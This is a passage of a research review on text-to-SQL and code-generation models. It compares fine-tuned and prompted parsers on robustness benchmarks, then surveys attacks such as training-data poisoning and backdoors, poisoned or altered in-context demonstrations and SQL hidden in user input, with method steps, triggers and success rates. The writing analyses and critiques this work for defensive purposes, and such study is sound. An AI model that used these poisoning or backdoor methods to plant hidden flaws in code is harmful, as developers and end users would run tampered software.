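PICARD had higher robust accuracy than Codex on eight of the nine kinds of reworded questions. Codex did worst when the new question no longer named a column. For questions like the one about teachers, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 51.1%, while PICARD's fell from 86.9% to 64.9%. Chang and colleagues think Codex had less exposure to conversational language because it was trained on the comments programmers write in code, though they call this explanation subjective.

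Another possible explanation is that Codex lacked information about which form of answer the benchmark accepts. "Which teachers are aged 32?" could reasonably be answered with names, ID numbers or whole rows, but only one of these counts as correct. PICARD was trained on 7,000 examples, from which it could learn that Spider's answers usually give the name. Codex probably had no such examples. Its prompt contained the table definitions and three sample rows per table, in the format that Rajkumar and colleagues had used without demonstrations, and Chang and colleagues mention no worked examples, though they call the method in-context learning. A few demonstrations might well have shown Codex the convention and narrowed the gap. The comparison is therefore most likely between fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting, and it doesn't show how a few-shot parser would have done.

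The exceptions among the reworded questions were those in which a value was written differently, such as "US" for "USA". On these, Codex's robust accuracy was 78.6% and PICARD's was 69.2%. PICARD finds values by matching text, which fails when the text differs. The sample rows in Codex's prompt may have shown it how values were written in the database.

Robust accuracy varied widely among the fine-tuned parsers, from 66.9% for T5-Base, the smallest version of T5 tested, to 83.0% for PICARD. Codex would have ranked second among them. The gap between the best and worst fine-tuned parsers is about 15 times the overall gap between PICARD and Codex, so someone choosing a parser would learn more from its size and design than from whether it was fine-tuned.

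### Newer models and a mixture of both methods

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Solid-SQL*, provide a comparison on Dr.Spider with newer models. The fine-tuned parser is CodeS-15B, which has 15 billion weights and extra training on SQL. MAC-SQL is a prompting method that splits the work between several calls to a general model. The third system is Liu and colleagues' own, Solid-SQL, which mixes the two approaches. Averaging their published figures by group gives the following accuracies on the altered cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the general model:

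| What changed | CodeS-15B (fine-tuned) | MAC-SQL (prompted) | Solid-SQL (mixed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 64.4% | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| Question | 75.2% | 67.7% | 76.3% |
| Question and query | 81.5% | 77.1% | 82.4% |
| All 17 kinds | 75.1% | 70.3% | 77.2% |

The pattern is broadly the same as before. The prompted system was slightly ahead when the database changed and well behind when the question changed. Its lead on databases came entirely from cases where the database stored information in another form, on which it scored 59.9% against 47.6%. It was behind on abbreviated column names and level on synonyms. Codex's clear advantage on renamed columns in the earlier test may therefore have come more from Codex itself, or from PICARD's weakness, than from prompting in general.

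Liu and colleagues report only the accuracy after perturbation for this test. Without the accuracy on the original versions, we can't tell whether a system with a lower score is more sensitive to perturbation or was less accurate to begin with.

Solid-SQL uses fine-tuning for the step where wording matters most, picking out the tables and columns that a question refers to. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small 8-billion-parameter model for this step alone, using about 22,000 question and query pairs, including versions reworded by another language model. A larger general model then writes the query from a prompt that contains the full schema, an instruction to focus on the selected tables and columns, and some retrieved demonstrations.

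Most of the small model's improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On Spider-Syn, the synonym version of Spider, fine-tuning raised its accuracy at choosing columns from 59.9% to 82.4%, and adding the reworded questions raised it to 84.2%. The number of demonstrations hardly mattered. With Llama 3 as the general model, Solid-SQL scored 74.0% on Spider-Syn with one demonstration and 73.9% with nine. Zhuo and colleagues found large gains from adding demonstrations to Codex's prompt, but their baseline had no demonstrations, and Codex had no separate model to find the right columns.

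All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so the gap on reworded questions may no longer be as large.

### What a fair comparison would need

A parser's starting accuracy affects how robust it looks. In Liu and colleagues' results with Llama 3, the prompting method DAIL-SQL scored 60.5% on Spider and 58.0% on Spider-Syn, a loss of 2.5 points. Solid-SQL fell from 82.1% to 74.6%, a loss of 7.5 points. DAIL-SQL lost less, both in points and as a share of its starting accuracy (4% against 9%), but Solid-SQL was still far more accurate on Spider-Syn's reworded questions. A parser that answers only the easiest questions may lose little accuracy, because it can often still answer them after they are reworded.

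A fair comparison would use parsers with similar standard accuracy, or at least report the loss both in percentage points and as a share of standard accuracy. Better still, it would list the questions each parser answered correctly before and after the change, so that readers could compare the parsers on the questions both answered correctly at first.

Labelled data and model size should also be equal, but they differ in these studies. PICARD learned from 7,000 labelled examples, while Codex probably had none in its prompt. Codex was also very likely much larger than PICARD, and size affects robustness as well as accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy rose from 66.9% for the smallest version of T5 to 78.5% for the largest, with every version fine-tuned on the same data. If Codex and PICARD had been the same size, fine-tuning might have performed better overall.

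PICARD was trained on Spider's training questions, which share their style with the test questions but concern different databases. Codex's training data from GitHub may have included the test questions themselves. If Codex had memorised the original versions, any change to the questions or databases should have reduced its performance more than PICARD's. That fits the results for reworded questions but not those for altered databases, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

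The cleanest experiment would use the same labelled examples both to prompt and to fine-tune one open model. It would then test both versions under identical perturbations, on databases created after the model's training ended. Rajkumar and colleagues similarly gave the same examples to Codex and T5, but these are different models, and the study did not test perturbations.

### Poisoning the training data

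Parsers need to withstand tampered examples as well as ordinary rewording. A fine-tuned parser that gets no demonstrations can't be misled by poisoned ones, but several experiments show that poisoning a small share of its training data is enough to plant a backdoor.

In *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in four text-to-SQL models, the largest being T5-3B. They fine-tuned each model on Spider's 7,000 training questions plus 420 poisoned examples. The poisoned examples paired three trigger sentences with three harmful commands, which would reveal database details, delete a system database or tie up the server. Each pair appeared once with each of the 140 training databases.

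They then entered the three trigger sentences for 20 databases that the models hadn't seen in training. All four models produced the planted command in all 60 cases. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 1.3 points and sometimes rose, so a developer who checked only the benchmark score would not have noticed the attack.

The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds because the triggers were whole sentences repeated word for word from training, so the models only had to memorise three sentences and their answers. The 60 cases amount to three tests repeated on 20 databases. The commands were also blatant, and Peng and colleagues themselves recommend blocking SQL keywords that an application never needs, which would stop at least the deletion. The experiment does show that a backdoor can carry over to new databases without lowering accuracy.

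In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller share of poisoned data and a less obvious flaw. They fine-tuned a version of CodeGen with 350 million weights on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) were poisoned. Their attack, CodeBreaker, was meant to make the model suggest code that leaves a web page open to cross-site scripting, in which an outsider runs their own code in a visitor's browser. They disguised the flaw in the poisoned files so that automatic scanners would miss it.

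Yan and colleagues took 40 unfinished programs and generated ten suggestions for each, with and without the trigger. After one pass through the training data, 178 of the 400 suggestions contained the working flaw when the trigger was a comment, compared with two when there was no trigger. After three passes, the numbers were 123 and zero. The poisoned models did no worse than a clean one on a standard programming test.

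A more realistic trigger worked almost as well but was harder to keep hidden. When the trigger was a line of code that web developers commonly write, 157 of 400 suggestions contained the flaw after one pass, but so did 32 of 400 suggestions generated without the trigger. These numbers somewhat favor the attack, because Yan and colleagues generated suggestions at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate. The model was also very small by current standards.

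More recently, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned three larger open models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, in *Poison with Style*. Their attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it as a secure coding model. The trigger is the formatting style of the developer's existing code, which many editors apply automatically, so nobody has to add a trigger to the prompt. In the most successful attack, a model with 32 billion weights produced code with the targeted flaw, a failure to check input properly, for 95% of the prompts in the trigger style. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

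### Persistence, cost and removal

Poisoning a model's training usually takes much more work than editing a demonstration. Yan and colleagues' attacker has to get files into public repositories and hope the victim collects them for training. Tran and colleagues' attacker needs about 14,000 to 33,000 training samples for each type of flaw, the computing power to fine-tune a large model, and developers willing to download it.

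In return, the attacker gets a backdoor in the weights that is present in every copy of the model, including those other people download, and keeps working after the attacker has lost all access.

A backdoor is also much harder to remove than a bad demonstration, because a developer can't simply delete a line from a model's weights. If the developer has the training data and can identify the bad examples, the safest course is to remove them and fine-tune a clean copy of the original model. Someone who downloaded an already fine-tuned model usually can't do this because they don't have the training data.

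Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning on instructions and adversarial training. According to the conference summary of *Poison with Style*, the paper's attack also withstood safety prompts and fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors.

A prompt-based parser also has weights that an attacker can poison, so prompting is less safe than it may look. The weights are often trained on data collected from public repositories, and a developer who uses a model through a company's interface cannot inspect the weights or the data. Prompting lets an attacker interfere through the prompt as well as through the training data.

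Users can also attack both kinds of parser through the questions they type. Peng and colleagues tested six commercial applications, including ChatGPT, several tools built on OpenAI's models, and a Baidu service with its own text-to-SQL system. They hid SQL in the input and got all six to produce harmful queries. On Baidu's service, which ran the queries itself, they obtained the name of the database user and made one server stop responding. The models had copied the hidden code into their queries, which has little to do with whether a developer prompted or fine-tuned them.

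Systems that combine prompting with fine-tuning are exposed to attacks on both. Solid-SQL did best in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it depends on a fine-tuned model, a general model from another company and a pool of examples for its prompts. An attacker who could tamper with any one of these might be able to change the queries the system generates.

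## Why models repeat the mistakes in their examples

A poisoned demonstration does harm only if the model follows it. Models often follow faulty examples, even when the faults are accidental, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations. Most of the supporting research uses tasks in which the model picks a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, so its findings may not apply to code.

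### Buggy solutions in Codex's prompt

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex with faulty examples in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the model. They used 158 short Python problems, each with a description and a set of tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs once too often or a single mistyped character. Programs like these often run without an error message but give a wrong answer.

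Codex had to solve each of 158 problems after seeing three others with their solutions, which were either all correct or all buggy. It wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with the size of the model. A comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues plotted the scores but didn't list them, so the gap is hard to quantify.

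Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that the model could have done what the user wanted but did something else. Codex learned to predict what comes next in code from GitHub, where buggy code probably tends to appear near more buggy code. Larger models are better at this prediction, which would explain why the gap grew with model size. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused Codex, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

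The experiment leaves two questions about poisoning unanswered. All three examples were buggy, so it doesn't show what one bad example among good ones would do. The score was the share of new solutions that passed their tests, which doesn't show whether Codex repeated the bugs it had seen or just wrote worse code in general.

### Bugs in unfinished code

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug in the program that the model had to finish. One of their problems asks whether a bank account that starts at zero ever falls below zero. A shortened version looks like this:

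```python
def below_zero(operations):
    """Return True if the balance ever falls below zero."""
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

The last line subtracts each operation from the balance instead of adding it. A model could still complete the program correctly by checking whether `balance` rises above zero, but the usual ending checks whether it falls below zero, which now gives the wrong answer.

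Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 such cases by replacing an operator with its opposite. They made a second set from programming contests, pairing a user's rejected program with the same user's accepted one. The best of the four models in their main comparison, a version of CodeGen with 2 billion weights, passed the tests at these rates:

| What the model received | Replaced operators | Contest programs |
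| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Buggy first part | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Problem without the first part | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Models did worse when given the buggy first part of a program than when given no first part. But Dinh and colleagues kept only cases in which the original ending no longer worked, so a model that wrote the usual ending was almost bound to fail. In about 90% of the CodeGen failures they sampled, the model's common endings were the same as the ones it wrote for the correct code.

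This is nearly the reverse of what happened to Codex. A model can overlook a bug in a demonstration without harming its output, because the demonstration isn't part of the new program, but if it overlooks a bug in unfinished code, it builds on that bug. The drop from 54.9% to 3.1% is therefore poor evidence that models imitate mistakes, though it matters to anyone who uses a coding assistant on a rough draft.

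When another model rewrote suspicious lines before CodeGen completed the code, CodeGen's score rose from 3.1% to 24.9% on code with replaced operators but fell from 54.9% to 49.6% when the starting code was correct.

### Whether the answers in demonstrations matter

One account of in-context learning implies that wrong answers in the prompt should do little damage. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Each model received 16 demonstrations, and replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

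Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences typically lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format the two together. On this view, the model learned to do the task in training and uses the demonstrations only to recognise it.

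Random labels are a mild test, though. In a two-label task, half of them are correct by chance, so the examples contain no consistent wrong rule for the model to follow. Even in this study, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the two labels in a growing share of the demonstrations, until every positive example was marked negative and the reverse. With all labels swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%, so text-davinci-002 mostly followed them. Small models hardly changed their answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also concludes that small models can't reverse their answers to match inverted labels.

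The two studies are compatible if small models mostly rely on what they already know, while large ones can also learn a new rule from the prompt. If Min and colleagues' account holds for code, a buggy solution should work about as well in a prompt as a correct one, since it has the same layout and subject. Codex's results go against that and fit Wei and colleagues' account better, because buggy examples did more harm to larger models.

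Their results also suggest which mistakes a model is likely to repeat. They compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, as most coding assistants now are. With swapped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. But the instruction-tuned versions were better than PaLM at learning the rule from the examples when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". An instruction-tuned coding model might well avoid copying a demonstration in which "more than" becomes `<`, because it learned the sign's meaning in training. If a demonstration wrongly shows that `status = 3` marks a cancelled order in a company's database, nothing the model learned in training would contradict it.

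### Right answers in the middle layers

A language model processes text in layers, each revising the results of the one before. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) converted the results after each layer into an answer, as if processing had stopped there, to find where the model begins to favor the wrong answer. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way.

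In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and with wrong demonstrations. Then, at a point that was similar across datasets for any one model, the two diverged. Accuracy continued to rise with correct demonstrations and fell with wrong ones. Removing the later layers therefore helped when the demonstrations were wrong:

| Model | Wrong labels: whole model | Wrong labels: late layers removed | Correct labels: whole model | Correct labels: late layers removed |
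| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The idea that the model works out the right answer and then discards it is only partly true, even of GPT-J, the clearest case in the table. Without its late layers, GPT-J scored 47.7% with wrong labels, still 16 points below its score with correct ones. GPT-NeoX gained less than one point when its late layers were removed, which is within the margin of error.

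If code works the same way, a model that has just seen buggy solutions may represent the correct next token in its middle layers and replace it near the end, but nobody in these studies tested this on programs. Halawi and colleagues suggest that a beginner who always uses the wrong method name is a similar case, because the mistake is a consistent relabelling.

### Copying from earlier in the prompt

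Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier parts of the text. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue a pattern that appeared earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token. The second uses those records to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the model more likely to write it again.

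Suppose the small prompt from the first section contains the demonstration with the reversed sign, and the model has written its own query as far as `AND population`. An induction head can attend to `population < 1000000` in the demonstration and raise the probability of `<`, without any check that `<` was right.

Halawi and colleagues identified five attention heads in GPT-J that focused on the labels of earlier examples of the same class as the new input. Disabling these heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, with little effect on accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. Disabling five random heads barely helped. This is good evidence that copying causes some of the errors, but most of the gap remained, perhaps because other heads also copy labels or because copying is only part of the explanation.

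Literal copying also can't explain a mistake that carries over to code with different names and structure. Two more recent studies describe less literal mechanisms. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words by meaning, alongside those that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines arithmetic examples in which every sum is one too high. Models learned to work out the real sum and then add one, so the wrong answer to a new sum didn't have to appear in the prompt. A model could plausibly learn an off-by-one error from code demonstrations in a similar way.

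### Inferring what kind of code to write

Another explanation treats demonstrations as evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues, whose theory Min and colleagues cite, describe in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs up the tasks that could have produced the prompt. In a simplified form:

$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{c} P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid \mathcal{M})$$

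Here $c$ is a possible task, and $P(c \mid \mathcal{M})$ is the probability of that task given the demonstrations $\mathcal{M}$. The model's answer $y$ to the new question $x$ mixes the answers that fit each task, weighted by those probabilities.

For code, the possible tasks could include "continue the work of a careful programmer" and "continue the work of a careless one". Suppose that 95% of programmers are careful and put a bug in 10% of their solutions, while the other 5% put a bug in 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference behaves:

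| Demonstrations in the prompt | Probability that the programmer is careless | Probability of a bug in the next solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 12.5% |
| Three correct | 0.5% | 10% |
| One buggy, two correct | 6% | 13% |
| Three buggy | 92% | 56% |

The pattern resembles Chen and colleagues' results, including their finding that Codex wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones. A larger model might be more affected by buggy examples because it is better at detecting the bugs. An instruction to write correct code would help only a little if such instructions are rare in the training data or make little difference to the code that follows them.

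Inference and copying could easily both operate in the same model, but they differ most in how much harm a single bad example can do. If the model infers what kind of code to write from the examples as a group, one buggy solution among three hardly matters because the other two outweigh it, whereas if it copies, one bad example can be enough, provided that it closely resembles the new request. This matters for security because an attacker who plants examples for retrieval may get only one of them into the prompt.

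### Correct labels with altered text

A demonstration with a correct answer can still mislead a model. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICLPoison, an attack that changes the example inputs but not their labels. The attacker may alter at most five words or characters, or add at most five tokens.

The attack chooses edits by how much they change the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. Earlier research had found that the hidden states at the end of the prompt summarize the task. To replace words, for instance, the attacker's software first finds the words whose removal changes the hidden states most. It then tries similar words in their place, one position at a time, and keeps those that change the hidden states most. It scores each edit by its effect on the layer it affects least, so a successful edit changes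 the hidden states at every layer.

He and colleagues tested the attack with five demonstrations per prompt. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences to mark as positive or negative, they got these accuracies with one layout of the prompt:

| Demonstrations | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Characters replaced | 26.8% | 86.1% |
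| Tokens added at the end | 20.4% | 82.3% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 18.5% | 81.5% |

Synonym changes lowered Llama 2's score by about 70 points, compared with 6.5 for random labels. The results were almost the same with two other prompt layouts. GPT-4's score fell much less, partly because the attacker couldn't access its hidden states and used changes designed for Llama 2.

Llama 2's score of 18.5% is strangely low, since guessing would give about 50%. The synonym attack also pushed accuracy below chance on the other four datasets. Either the model systematically chose wrong labels, or it often wrote something that wasn't one of the labels. The second seems more likely if the attack disrupts the model's summary of the task, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

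Some of the "synonyms" may be opposites. He et al. chose words with similar numerical representations, and the kind they used often places opposites close together because they appear in similar sentences. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review marked positive would make the label wrong.

These results are for a pool in which the attacker had altered every example. With only 10% of the pool altered, accuracy fell by a little over 7 points. About 41% of prompts with five random examples would then contain at least one altered example, usually just one. If accuracy fell only on those prompts, it fell by roughly 17 points on average. A single altered example therefore seems to reduce accuracy substantially, though far less than five altered examples do.

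An example with a correct label can still be unsafe because the model processes the whole example, including the wording of the question and any stray characters. A developer who checks only that each SQL query in a prompt returns the right rows would miss an altered question. A query can also be right in one case but a bad example to copy for others. Codex's query for the smallest state, from the first section, misses a state when two tie. Code can also pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw, and attackers who plant vulnerable code rely on this.

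### Corrupted steps in text-to-SQL

Faulty material in a prompt can still be better than none. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios*, broke difficult questions into smaller steps, each with a short description and a piece of SQL, and put the steps in the prompt. They then corrupted some of the steps at five levels of severity, by breaking the SQL, contradicting the logic, referring to the database wrongly or deleting a step altogether. These were the accuracies for three of the nine models:

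| Model | No steps | Intact steps | Most severe corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 28.9% | 46.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.9% | 47.0% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30.9% | 46.3% | 32.7% |

The highest level of corruption removed 70% to 95% of the benefit of the steps, depending on the model. All nine models stayed above their baseline without steps, but some were only just above it.

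The steps belong to the question the model has to answer, so they aren't demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues had language models derive them from the correct query, so each intact step reveals part of the answer. That probably explains why the models stayed above the baseline. A demonstration for a different question helps less, and fewer faults could cancel its benefit. The models could also ignore a bad step and write the query from scratch, whereas Dinh and colleagues' models had to build on the buggy line.

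### Tests on newer models

Zheng and colleagues' study dates from August 2026 but used models that were already old. No one seems to have published a repeat of Chen and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is about a model's own earlier mistakes, which stay in the conversation and can act like faulty demonstrations.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns. Errors in the history made further errors more likely. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the study, this happened regardless of size in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The effect disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering. Prompting models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem,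 but removing older turns from the history helped in a test on Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights.

Current coding models usually have a thinking mode, so they may be less prone than Codex to repeating mistakes. But noticing a subtle bug in somebody else's code is harder than recomputing a running total, and harder still if an attacker has disguised the bug.

### From labels to programs

Some of these findings can't carry over to code because a program has no single opposite. Swapping "positive" and "negative" gives a consistent wrong rule that a model can learn from 32 examples. Bugs in real code vary between examples, and a prompt has room for fewer programs than film reviews, so bugs should be harder to learn as a rule unless an attacker repeats the same one. However, the small losses that Min and colleagues measured with random labels don't show how much harm broken code would do, because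 random programs, unlike random labels, are almost never right by chance.

Faulty demonstrations can also do more harm as the output gets longer. An influence that would barely show when a model picks a single label could seriously damage a program, because a program involves many choices and one wrong choice can ruin it. Suppose a program has 30 places where the model could go wrong, and faulty demonstrations raise the chance of an error at each from 0.5% to 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance of a faultless program falls from 86% to 55%.

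The missing experiment would vary the share of faulty examples in a coding prompt and record whether the model repeats their faults. *MIR-Bench* (2025) uses a similar design for a simpler task, in which models infer a function from input-output pairs, a set share of which have wrong outputs. A test on whole programs that also varied how closely the faulty examples resemble the new request could show how much of the problem comes from copying and how much from inference.

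## Attack experiments that alter the demonstrations

Someone who supplies the demonstrations can choose which mistakes the model sees. Researchers have tested several attacks of this kind, and most changed the model's output in a large share of trials. But the model writes insecure code in only a few of the experiments. In the others, it picks a wrong label, writes a worse summary or calls a function that the attacker has already installed. Many of the attackers also have enough access to do the same harm more simply.

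### Triggers in classification examples

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor without mislabeling any example. In their film-review test, they added the same short sentence to the end of several negative reviews in the prompt, so the model could learn to associate the sentence with the label "negative". When the sentence appeared at the end of a positive review, the model usually marked that review as negative.

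ICLAttack had an average success rate of about 95% across three classification datasets on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The success rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when they contain the trigger.

The attack's success depends heavily on where the trigger sentence is placed. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the trigger at the end of each review, 36.2% with it at the start and 19.8% with it at a random point. A trigger at the end comes just before the label, where an induction head could easily copy the label that followed it in the demonstrations. A program has no single label in a fixed place, so this result may not carry over to code.

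A second version of ICLAttack puts the trigger in the template, the fixed wording around each example. The user doesn't have to type anything unusual, but the attacker has to control the wording around the user's question as well as the demonstrations.

BadChain, an attack by Xiang and colleagues, works on prompts whose demonstrations show the reasoning before each answer. The attacker adds a trigger phrase to some of the example questions and a false step to their reasoning, which makes their answers wrong. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example in which the extra step reverses the sign of a result. Unlike ICLAttack, BadChain leaves wrong answers in the prompt that a careful reader could find.

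### Renaming variables in code examples

Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, attacked demonstrations that contain code. Their method, DICE, changes only the names of local variables, so the example code behaves exactly as before. In the bank-account program from the previous section, for instance, `balance` might become `amount`. DICE works in four steps:

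1. It compares the user's code with a collection of examples and picks the most similar ones.
2. It deletes each variable from an example in turn and measures how much the model's output changes, to find the variables that matter most.
3. It gets possible new names for each variable from a language model and keeps the 40 closest in meaning to the old name.
4. Starting with the variable that matters most, it tries the new names one at a time and runs the model on each version. It stops when the model's answer changes. If no name works, it keeps the most harmful one and moves on to the next variable.

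Ge and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a tool that finds demonstrations for other people's prompts. The tool supplies good demonstrations unless it detects a chosen keyword in the code, in which case it alters them. Because the tool detects the keyword, the model doesn't have to learn it.

They tested two open models, CodeLlama with 7 billion weights and StarChat with 16 billion. Two of the tasks have only two possible answers. In defect detection, the model decides whether a C function contains a vulnerability, and in clone detection, whether two Java methods do the same thing. These were the accuracies with up to five demonstrations:

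| Task and model | No demonstrations | Five unaltered | Five altered | Reported success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects, CodeLlama | 49.8% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 41.2% |
| Defects, StarChat | 49.5% | 60.3% | 14.6% | 50.0% |
| Clones, CodeLlama | 53.5% | 79.1% | 29.1% | 44.9% |
| Clones, StarChat | (misprint) | 83.9% | 19.1% | 40.8% |

(The paper gives 4.85% for the missing figure, which is impossible alongside the other score published for the same test.)

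With altered demonstrations, both models were far less accurate than with no demonstrations or than guessing, which would give about 50%. An attack that overturned answers regardless of whether they were right couldn't have lowered accuracy this far. Even reversing every one of StarChat's answers about defects would have left accuracy at about 40%. Most of the answers DICE overturned must therefore have been right, which suggests that the attacker needs to know the right answer to each question. Someone trying to hide a particular flaw would know that answer, but someone interfering with strangers' code often wouldn't.

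The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported accuracies and attack success rates are inconsistent. Accuracy can't fall by more percentage points than the share of answers that the attack turned from right to wrong. Yet StarChat's accuracy on clones fell by 64.9 points with a reported success rate of 40.8%. The same problem appears in seven of the 12 combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations. The two measures may come from different subsets of the questions, or one of them may be wrong.

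In prompts with only one demonstration, altering it lowered accuracy by 14 to 32 percentage points. With five demonstrations, the attack did more damage but had to run the model many more times. On defect detection, each successful attack took about 250 runs of CodeLlama or 114 runs of StarChat.

Ge and colleagues also had six people with coding experience rate the altered examples. The raters found them more natural than examples produced by two older attack methods. The comparison didn't include unaltered code, so it doesn't show that a reader would fail to notice the changes.

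### Whether altered examples are worse than none

DICE's results on what the paper calls generation tasks are harder to interpret. The models summarised Java or Python code in English in one task and translated Java into C# in the other. Ge and colleagues report losses of up to 61.72% on these tasks, averaged over three measures of how closely the output matches a reference text. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two texts share, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, and METEOR matches individual words.

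The loss of 61.72% is relative to the score with good demonstrations. A developer would also want to know how the altered demonstrations compare with none:

| CodeLlama's task | Measure | No demonstrations | Unaltered | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java summaries, one demonstration | BLEU | 6.64 | 11.22 | 7.94 |
| | ROUGE-L | 16.70 | 22.96 | 16.36 |
| | METEOR | 15.43 | 18.36 | 13.19 |
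| Java to C#, seven demonstrations | BLEU | 0.74 | 58.63 | 18.20 |
| | ROUGE-L | 8.32 | 66.79 | 32.72 |
| | METEOR | 11.74 | 58.36 | 20.31 |

The 61.72% comes from the translation results, in which CodeLlama still did much better with the altered demonstrations than with none. It scored almost zero without demonstrations, perhaps because it didn't produce plain C# in the expected form. The altered demonstrations still showed it what the output should look like.

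For summaries, the altered examples gave a higher BLEU score than no examples but a lower METEOR score in all 16 combinations of language, model and number of demonstrations. One possible explanation is that a model without examples may write a long summary, which contains more of the reference's words but also many others. METEOR mostly rewards the matches, while BLEU penalises the extra words. If so, the altered demonstrations still led the models to write shorter summaries, but the content got worse.

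Some of these figures may also be copying errors. Three of StarChat's scores for Java summaries with three altered demonstrations reappear among its scores for Python summaries with one. Two of its translation scores reappear in CodeLlama's results.

DICE's search is expensive to run on a commercial model, so Ge and colleagues used CodeLlama to create altered demonstrations, then tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo. They optimised the demonstrations on a set of questions instead of a single one so that they would work for many requests. The largest performance loss was 24.18%, for GPT-4 Turbo on Java summaries with three demonstrations. (This result is labelled Python in the paper's text but Java in its table.) The other seven losses ranged from 2.6% to 13.0%. All four Python losses were below 5%, small enough that they could come from the choice of test questions.

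None of these measures involves running the code. A translated program can match nearly all of the reference and still fail because of one wrong operator, or match little of it and work correctly. The experiment therefore shows that renamed variables can make a model's output less like the reference, but not that an attacker could use them to insert a chosen security flaw into a program.

### A backdoor in code generation

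*BadCodePrompt* (Qu, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether poisoned demonstrations can make a model add unwanted code to a new program. The attack inserted a trigger and a chosen pattern of code into the demonstrations. For example, some demonstrations might have the same phrase in the request and an extra logging line in the code. A model that learns this pattern will add the line whenever a user's request contains the phrase.

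Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report an average success rate of up to 98.53% for GPT-4 on two benchmarks, and say that the attack didn't affect what the generated programs did, so a developer who only runs the program's tests would probably not notice the added code.

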